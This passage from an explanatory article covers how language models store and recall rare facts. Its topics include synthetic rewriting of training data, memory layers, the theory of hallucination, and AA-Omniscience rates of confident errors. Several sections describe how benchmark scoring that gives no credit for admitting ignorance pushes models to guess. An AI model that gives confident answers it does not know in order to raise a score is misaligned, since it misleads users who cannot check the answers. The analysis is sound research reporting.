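Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation for each added token seems to help even when the text has no useful content. But the benefit is limited, and results on these questions got worse once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

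The content of the thoughts also helps. Gekhman and colleagues collected the related facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had first named Jitari Malla. Given the list of earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra, whereas filler of similar length didn't help. Over as many as 100 attempts per question, such facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking. (With that many attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses, especially for years.)

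The opening passage in WikiProfile's encoding test gives a model similar reminders, so the test partly measures recall with generous hints. Thinking lets a model generate some of these hints itself.

Those hints can be false. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of final answers were right when all the checked facts in the model's thoughts were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false recollections and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. So thinking can help a model recall a stored fact, but it can also lead the model to invent a fact and then base a wrong answer on it.

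### Knowledge that never reaches an answer

If thinking can recover stored facts, the model may also store others that thinking doesn't recover. An earlier paper, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), looked for such facts inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it.

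They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. To measure knowledge, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score obtainable from the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

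On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is striking evidence of hidden knowledge, but it may overstate how much there is. The right answer is always a real author or record label, whereas some of the model's wrong answers may be invented names, so the probe may partly be detecting which names are real. Recognising a supplied answer is also easier than producing it.

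Recall can also be partial. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests 32 models on 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give different answers. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52% of questions, gave only one on 45%, and failed on 2%. Thinking raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models tested both with and without thinking.

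Models gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the less common account, so exposure seems to matter for each version of a fact separately. No model gave every account for 206 of the questions. It isn't clear whether a model that leaves out 27 August never stored the date, failed to recall it, or treated it as a mistake.

### Where storage becomes the limit

The claim that scale now matters less is based on facts from Wikipedia, which doesn't include most rare facts. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent. *Blind Men and the Elephant* points out that developers also often repeat Wikipedia during training. A model may therefore see each fact on a rarely visited page many times, while it may see a fact about a village brass band with no page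 only once or twice.

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests rarer facts. Its seventh and rarest tier includes questions about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking added only 2.3 points on average. It helped in 18 pairs, with effects ranging from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7.

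On WikiProfile, by contrast, thinking raised the share of facts that GPT-5 knew from 62% to 84%. Part of the difference comes from the rules. WikiProfile includes reverse questions, with which thinking helps most, and Li's scoring penalises models that become more cautious when they think. But even under identical rules, the benefit should depend on how rare the facts are:

gain from thinking = share stored × share of those not recalled directly × share of those that thinking recovers

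Suppose thinking recovers half of the stored facts that a model can't recall directly. With invented numbers for three levels of rarity, the formula gives:

| Facts | Stored | Of those, recalled directly | Errors from missing facts | Errors from failed recall | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100% | 98% | 0 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Moderately rare | 90% | 65% | 10 points | 32 points | 16 points |
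| Very rare | 5% | 40% | 95 points | 3 points | 1.5 points |

Thinking helps little with common facts, because the model already recalls them, or with very rare facts, because it has stored so few. For facts in between, failed recall causes most of the errors. WikiProfile's less popular facts resemble this middle group, and Li's seventh tier probably resembles the very rare facts. The average benefit across all seven of Li's tiers includes both extremes, so it is small even if thinking helps a lot in the middle.

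An experiment by Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, fits this account. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, to think in ways that led to correct trivia answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the much harder SimpleQA, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Both are relative increases of about a sixth, as we would expect if training improved recall by a similar proportion on both tests but the model had stored far fewer of the SimpleQA answers. The comparison is imperfect because the model had practised on questions from TriviaQA but not from SimpleQA.

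The point at which storage becomes the main limit also depends on the model. In Li's sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it. Unless it had been declining to answer, it must have stored many of these facts without being able to recall them directly. But Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the much more prominent facts in WikiProfile, so it would miss most of them even with perfect recall.

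## Can training teach rare facts without a larger model?

A developer can make a rare fact appear more often in the training text than it does on the web. If a parish history mentions a brass band's founding year once, the developer can have a language model restate the page a hundred times in new words and add the results to the training text. This adds a hundred exposures to the fact without enlarging the model being trained. Copying the page a hundred times would be simpler, but it works badly.

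### Five biographies instead of one

Before their work on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models by training them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

A model that read a single biography of each person hundreds of times could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence orders, the model answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording alone gave 41%, and five different sentence orders without rewording gave 70%. Without this variety, a model more than five times larger still failed after 1,350 passes over the single biographies.

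To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to read each detail from the model's internal activity. With one biography per person, a probe couldn't identify the employer until just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography, so it couldn't retrieve the employer from the name alone. With five shuffled versions of each biography, probes could identify all six details as soon as the name appeared.

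Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. Real training text describes many famous people in many ways, so real models probably learn facts from a single page better than the models in these experiments did. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to include rewritten versions of rare but important material in pretraining, since fine-tuning is often too late. They add that a small model can do the rewriting, because it doesn't need to have stored the facts.

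### Connecting the contents of a small library

A page can be rephrased in only a limited number of ways. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried EntiGraph, which generates text about how the things in a document relate to one another. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then wrote about pairs and triples of them with the document in its prompt. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount.

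They trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through this text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Training on the original documents instead lowered accuracy, and plain rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew.

GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so its existing knowledge alone can't explain the smaller model's score. The Llama model without EntiGraph training scored 60.4% when it could look up passages, so EntiGraph provided about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining EntiGraph with retrieval gave 62.6%.

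Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of generated text, but Yang and colleagues expect it to level off. In their mathematical model, the generated text only rearranges what the documents contain, which makes indirect connections easier to learn but can't supply a fact that nobody could deduce from the documents.

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, have the model generate study methods suited to each document, such as a timeline for a historical period or a set of quiz questions. The model then applies each method to the document, and the results become training text.

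The main test of Active Reading used 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7% correctly before this training. Repeated training on the relevant articles raised that to 16%, training on paraphrases to 26%, and training on generated questions and answers to 48%. Active Reading reached 66%, or 63% without a hint that the model was preparing for a trivia contest. Each generated set had about 4 billion words, so the differences between them came from variety rather than volume. Study text written by a 70-billion-parameter model worked no better than text the 8B model wrote itself.

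The 66% equals the same model's score when it was given the right article. That score is low, though, since a larger Llama model scored 91% with the articles.

These articles make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other articles, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They recovered it by making larger adjustments at each training step and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. The study text for the target articles still came to about 21 billion tokens, or roughly 3.5 million per article, which probably gave each fact hundreds of exposures or more. That may explain why the mixing didn't destroy recall, as diluting biographies with web text did in experiments by Gu and colleagues.

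The partly trained versions of the model made confident errors about rare facts. When asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

For the full-scale run, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on four passes through this text and an equal amount of ordinary text, 8 trillion tokens in all. Its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 17.1% and close to DeepSeek-V3 at 24.9%. If the model answered every question, confident errors fell from about 93% to 76% of its answers.

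So the gain persists at scale, but much of it is lost in the drop from 66% to 23.5%. Limited storage capacity may be part of the reason. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2,700 bits per article, or roughly 53 facts of 50 bits each, if it stores nothing else. There was also far less study text per article than in the small experiment.

The model improved by only two points on Natural Questions and four on TriviaQA, where the larger models stayed well ahead. Scores on most general tests changed little, but the model's score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.0% to 39.4% on MBPP, a programming test. It isn't clear whether the facts displaced these skills or whether the added text contained too little mathematics and code.

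### Adding storage without much computation

If a model lacks room for rare facts, a developer can add parameters that take little computation to use. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced a few layers of a model with a large table of learned entries. Each entry has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For every token, the layer compares the model's internal state with the keys, picks the closest matches and passes on a weighted mix of their values. The table can have millions of entries, but each token uses only a few. The main work at answer time is moving those entries through the chip's memory, and the team had to write its own low-level code to make this fast.

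Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the text itself as the key. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that takes the last two or three tokens, ignores differences such as capital letters, and uses a fixed formula to convert them into positions in a table. It then fetches the numbers stored there. A gate compares these numbers with the model's internal state, which reflects the wider context, and suppresses them if they don't fit. The gate tends to let the numbers through at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

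Because the positions depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the entries before the model needs them. The table can therefore be stored in ordinary memory instead of the scarce, expensive memory on AI chips. Two test models generated text only 2% to 3% more slowly with a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way.

The table below compares models with about the same computation per token, with and without the added storage.

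| Base model | Added storage | TriviaQA | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | Memory layers, 128 billion | 32.6 → 62.1 | Natural Questions, 7.8 → 20.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | Memory layers, 64 billion | 63.6 → 68.2 | Natural Questions, 25.2 → 27.1 |
| 26.7 billion, mixture-of-experts | Engram, 5.7 billion in place of some experts | 48.8 → 50.7 | PopQA, 19.2 → 19.4 |
| 26.7 billion, mixture-of-experts | Engram, 18.5 billion, for a larger total | 48.8 → 51.8 | PopQA, 19.2 → 21.2 |

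The smallest model improved greatly. On TriviaQA, it nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the computation. The 8-billion-parameter model improved much less. Berges and colleagues also report that memory layers outperform mixture-of-experts models of similar size. However, their largest mixture-of-experts model did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the ordinary model it extended, so it may have been a weak baseline.

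Engram's results are less encouraging for rare facts. At equal size and computation, it raised the score by 0.2 points on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and by 5 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues say the lookup means the early layers don't have to piece together familiar names, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. When they switched Engram off in a trained model, the model's TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its former level, and they conclude that Engram is the main store of facts. That may go too far, because a model that can no longer recognise the name in a question will fail to answer even if the fact is elsewhere in its weights.

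Another design stores rare knowledge separately. In Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a small model has access to a large bank of parameters and fetches a block suited to the current text. A 160-million-parameter model with an 18-million-parameter block performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The gains were clearest on long-tail text.

None of these designs gives a model more exposures to a rare fact. They should help most where a model has seen a fact often enough but lacks room for it, which fits the large gains for the smallest model. Extra room can also make somewhat rarer facts worth storing, but for the rarest facts, the promising approach is to combine these designs with rewritten text. Lin and colleagues single out such designs as especially interesting for learning more facts.

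DeepSeek has already built the storage half into a product. Its 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes a model of the same name whose Engram tables have 196 billion parameters.

### When new facts cause new errors

One known risk of adding facts late in training is that the model becomes less accurate about facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so they measured the effect on knowledge the model already had.

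The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had barely learned them. With longer training, the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. After training on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set, so learning where a place is located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned more generally to give answers that its stored knowledge didn't support.

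They tested three remedies. Early stopping and removing the unknown facts both prevented most of the damage, but neither teaches the model anything new. The third remedy replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When the training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave confident wrong answers to about 22% of all test questions, compared with 57% without the relabelling, but its overall accuracy fell from 43% to 36%.

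The later paper *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer also become more likely in unrelated contexts, which is one possible mechanism. However, all of Gekhman and colleagues' results come from one model and short questions. Training on rewritten documents may be safer than training on bare questions and answers. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise the articles from memory, then compared how the summaries changed when they requested more detail. The model trained on the original text added many false claims and few relevant ones, while the EntiGraph model added more relevant claims and only a few more false ones. This suggests that the hazard comes largely from training a model to state facts it hasn't properly stored, and that enough varied exposures reduce it.

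### The cost of a billion facts

Suppose a developer wants to give a billion rare facts 100 exposures each. At about 20 tokens per restatement, as in the biographies of Gu and colleagues, the extra text comes to

10^9 facts × 100 exposures × 20 tokens = 2 × 10^12 tokens

Two trillion tokens would add about 7% to a training text of 30 trillion. A model would need to generate only half a trillion of them if it wrote 25 versions of each fact and training passed over those versions four times. At 50 bits per fact and 1 bit per parameter, the facts would take up about 50 billion parameters. That is 5% of a trillion-parameter model, but far more than an 8-billion-parameter model has.

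The experiments used much more text per fact. Lin and colleagues trained on 4 trillion tokens of study text from 6 million articles. If each article contains 50 facts worth learning, that is about 13,000 tokens per fact, or 13 trillion tokens for a billion facts. Yang and colleagues trained on 700 generated tokens for every token of source text, counting both passes. If a fact takes up 20 tokens in the source, a billion facts would need 14 trillion tokens. Some of that text also teaches connections between facts, so 2 trillion tokens is a plausible minimum and 14 trillion is a cautious estimate. A very large model may need fewer than 100 exposures, which would lower both figures.

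In the earlier list of 10^12 facts, about 53 million reach 100 exposures without intervention. Raising the next billion to that level would increase that number about twentyfold. However, those billion facts account for only about 11% of all mentions, and 99.9% of the list would still have fewer than 100 exposures.

Rewriting also needs a correct source. If the parish history has the wrong year, training will repeat that year a hundred times, and the model is likely to give it with confidence.

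### Will developers bother?

A model has limited capacity, so teaching it rare facts without enlarging it may weaken its other abilities. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which small models favored learning rules over facts, while larger ones stored facts but were worse at applying rules to new cases. Customers pay for reasoning and programming, so few developers would accept the losses in mathematics and code that Lin and colleagues measured. Retrieval is also a strong alternative. It beat EntiGraph in Yang and colleagues' test with no extra training, and an index is easier to update than a model. Li found no progress among open models of a given size, which suggests that few developers have rewritten rare facts on a large scale so far.

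However, Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval needs extra storage and longer inputs, and slows answers down. It also works poorly for complex or indirect questions, where a model may do better if it can relate facts in its own weights. Some models also have to work without a connection, on a phone or inside a secure network. Lookup tables that take little compute weaken the capacity argument too. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they moved 20% to 25% of a model's inactive parameters from experts to Engram, one such table. A developer might therefore add a table to improve reasoning and also gain room for facts.

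The cost of training on a few trillion tokens is therefore not the main obstacle for a company that already trains on tens of trillions. Developers are more likely to teach rare facts selectively, in areas such as drug interactions, case law or a client's own documents, where someone will pay for the answers and check the sources. Topics with little commercial demand, such as village brass bands, will probably come later.

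## Does a model that knows more guess less when it does not know?

However well developers teach a model, it will not learn most rare facts. Its share of confident errors therefore depends on what it does with questions it can't answer. A base model, which continues text, will usually supply something plausible. A proof shows that a well-trained base model must do so at a certain minimum rate.

### A minimum error rate for base models

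*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model that imitates its training text well will state false facts at a rate close to or above the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the share of all mentions of facts in the training text that are of facts mentioned exactly once. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

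Suppose a text contains a million statements of people's birth dates. 200,000 of them are the only statement about that person, so the singleton rate is 20%. The other 800,000 repeat the dates of better-known people. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't include that person's birth date. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model that imitates the source will therefore give birth dates for new people about a fifth of the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

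The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how much is missing from the text altogether. It doesn't imply that a model can't memorise a fact it has seen once.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, give the full bound:

share of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here *n* is the number of training statements, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and e^(−m) is roughly the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. With a million statements, a 10% risk and 36,500 possible dates per person, the last two terms are about 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The minimum in the example is then 19.4%, minus any miscalibration.

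Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from how often things occur in the source. To calculate it, Miao and Kearns group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compare the total probability the model gives each group with the group's true total. A model that only recited its training text would make no errors, but it would never mention anyone new, and new people make up 20% of what the source produces. Its miscalibration would be about 20 points, and the bound would drop to zero.

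Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route, which also covers prompts and replies of "I don't know". They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The base model's verdict on a statement is "true" if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

share of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − miscalibration

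In the birthday example, the model gives the true dates of new people too little probability to pass the threshold. Those dates make up 20% of the true half of the test, or 10% of the whole test, and doubling that gives 20%. If the statements give only the day and month, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the second term subtracts only 0.3 points from that 20%.

A base model should be well calibrated after pretraining. If it gave all the statements above the threshold too much probability, scaling those probabilities down by a single factor would lower its loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Both proofs assume error-free training text, so errors in real text will probably add to the model's errors.

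### How the minimum changes with scale

Under Zipf's law, the singleton rate falls slowly as the training text grows. If the text contains *D* mentions of facts and p(k) is the chance that a mention concerns fact *k*, the expected singleton rate is

sum over all facts of p(k) × (1 − p(k))^(D − 1)

This is almost the same sum that Hutter used for a learner with a perfect memory, with *D* − 1 in place of *D*. Most singletons lie around the rank where a fact has an expected exposure count of 1. With a Zipf exponent of 1 + *a*, that rank grows as D^(1/(1 + a)), and so does the number of singletons. Dividing by *D* gives the rate:

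singleton rate = constant × D^(1/(1 + a)) / D = constant / D^(a/(1 + a))

The quantization model gives the same exponent for the unlearned share when text is the bottleneck. If *a* is 0.24, ten times as much text lowers the singleton rate to 64% of its original value, and if *a* is 0.083, it lowers the rate to 84%.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum. But most models are well above it, because a single exposure is rarely enough to learn a fact. In the earlier list of 10^12 facts with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*, a text with 150 billion mentions has a singleton rate of about 17%. The facts a model hasn't learned account for 35% of mentions if it needs 100 exposures to learn a fact, and 27% if it needs ten.

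On these assumptions, a larger model that needed fewer exposures could at best halve a base model's errors, from 35% to 17%. Getting below 17% would require more training text, or a model that departs from that text by giving less information.

### An experiment with film facts

Miao and Kearns tested the bound with 20,000 true statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They repeated the statements at different frequencies, drawn from Zipf's law and other distributions, and sampled 5,000 of them as training text. Then they trained bigram models, which learn only how often one item follows another, and had each model generate 5,000 statements.

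When they varied the Zipf exponent, the singleton rate changed widely and the share of false statements changed with it. They also held the singleton rate constant and raised miscalibration by counting some training statements an extra time. The models then made fewer false statements, as the bound allows. They found a similar relationship between singletons and errors when they gave real language models film facts in prompts.

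The results fit the theory, but a bigram model is a poor stand-in for a language model. After "Science Fiction", for example, it can give the year of any science fiction film, so it makes errors even about films in its training text. Miao and Kearns found that models that use more of the preceding items made fewer errors at the same singleton rate. This is consistent with the idea that greater capacity brings a model closer to the minimum.

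They also suggest that developers may be wrong to remove duplicates from training text so thoroughly. That doesn't quite follow. Training on a statement twice lowers the share of false statements in what the model writes unprompted, because the model repeats that statement more often, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a different film.

### Why not just say "I don't know"?

Kalai and Vempala's claim that language models "must" hallucinate applies to calibrated base models. People mostly use assistants, which developers have changed further in post-training. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The theory also does not rule out a useful assistant that answers when it knows the fact and declines otherwise.

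Other theorists have found a trade-off between avoiding false output and producing the full variety of valid output. This matters when a model writes open-ended text, but a model that declines a question it would have got wrong loses no valid output.

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than admitting ignorance. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, that one will rank higher. Developers who tune their models for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

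A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than not answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and a guess has probability *p* of being right. The guess gains p − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than c/(1 + c). The chance of being right therefore has to be above 50% when the penalty is one point, and above 90% when it is nine points.

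Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks to change their scoring. One prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, has since moved in that direction. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine tests and gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate.

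Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 36. Under this scoring, guessing on one of the declined questions would add about 0.09 points to the Index if the answer were right and subtract 0.125 if it were wrong. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 59%. However, HLE-Diamond, another test in the Index with a weight of 10%, still gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

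The argument about incentives is persuasive, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would train the same large model under both kinds of scoring and compare how often it guessed.

### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Models answer its 6,000 questions on 42 topics without tools. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the test has a summary score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and counts a refusal as zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

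The best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, so it gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version of the test.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and published a new sample. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published answers.

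### Rates in autumn 2026

The leading models score similarly on many tests but differ widely in how often they guess. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most thinking, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at the same setting in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists far lower rates for Google's models, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, both at high effort.

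Calculating confident-error shares also requires accuracies. Artificial Analysis lists accuracy only for the top few entries, but the others follow from the summary score. This score is accuracy minus the confident-error share, which in turn is (1 − accuracy) times the hallucination rate. Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (summary score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Gemini 4 Carbon has a summary score of 54, so its accuracy is (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 48, the formula gives 65%, close to the 66% listed for the same model at the next effort level down.

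| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Confident-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably 66% or more | 59% | about 20% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% or less | 4% | 2% to 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy and its summary score of 46. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis reports only that its accuracy is second to Fable's. Argon's summary score isn't among the top three, so it is at most 46, and its accuracy is therefore at most about 48%.

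In this table, the models that answer more questions correctly also guess more. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. For someone who can't check the answers, Carbon is the better choice unless a right answer helps them almost twice as much as a wrong one harms them.

Five models are too few to establish a general rule. The pattern could just reflect the choices of three companies, since both Google models are at the bottom of the table.

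### Do the two versions of the test agree?

Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions of its benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate, for example, was 15% on the first version and 4% on version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from an implied 73% to 69%. The 73% follows from its accuracy of 67% and summary score of 43 on the first version.

Faulty questions may explain the difference. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, however cautious it is. Argon's answers were marked wrong on only about 7.5% of questions in the first version, so a small share of faulty questions could have accounted for much of that rate. The same faults would explain much less of Fable's rate, which was 24%. Google may also have updated Argon between the two tests.

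GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% comes from the old version of the test and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from the new one, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's models started guessing more.

### Three ways to reduce confident errors

Older and newer models can be compared within the first version. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

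| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Confident-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

All three companies reduced confident errors, but in different ways. Google's newer model answers slightly fewer questions correctly than the older one, so its entire improvement comes from guessing less. This change began before Gemini 4. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's, which puts the rate for 3.1 Pro at about 50%.

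OpenAI's newer model was more accurate and guessed less when it did not know, but guessing less accounted for most of the fall in its confident-error share. If only accuracy had changed, the share would have fallen from 38% to 34%, and if only the hallucination rate had changed, it would have fallen to 21%. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the earlier GPT-5.5's 14-point gain in summary score over GPT-5.4 largely to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

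The two Anthropic models differ in the other direction. The newer one knows far more and guesses on a larger share of the remaining questions. With its higher accuracy and the older model's hallucination rate, its confident-error share would have been 19% instead of 24%. (Claude Fable is a different line of models from Claude Opus, so this is a comparison of Anthropic's leading models at two dates.)

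Models that know more don't reliably guess less when they don't know the answer. When they do guess less, developers have probably trained them to. Google's improvement is the clearest evidence, since guessing fell by five-sixths with no gain in accuracy.

### A rate that can rise without more errors

The hallucination rate can make a model look worse when it learns more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 10 wrong, but now out of 30, so its rate rises to 33%.

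The model's errors have not changed. As accuracy rises, the questions it declines make up a smaller part of those it doesn't answer correctly, and the errors it can't recognise make up a larger part. This may explain some of the increase between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't affect the confident-error share, which is a good reason to look at that share first.

The quirk can also affect comparisons by model size. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were generally more accurate on AA-Omniscience, but size did not predict well how often a model guessed. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for the first version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, followed by two other fairly small models from the G9v3 family, at 12% and 13%. On version 1.1, two leading Google models have the lowest rates.

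Gemini 4 Carbon reaches 11% while getting more than half the questions right, which is much harder than declining nearly everything.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

To abstain without losing many right answers, a model needs an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that good calibration doesn't guarantee such a signal. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

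A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They were only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies, a task close to recalling rare facts.

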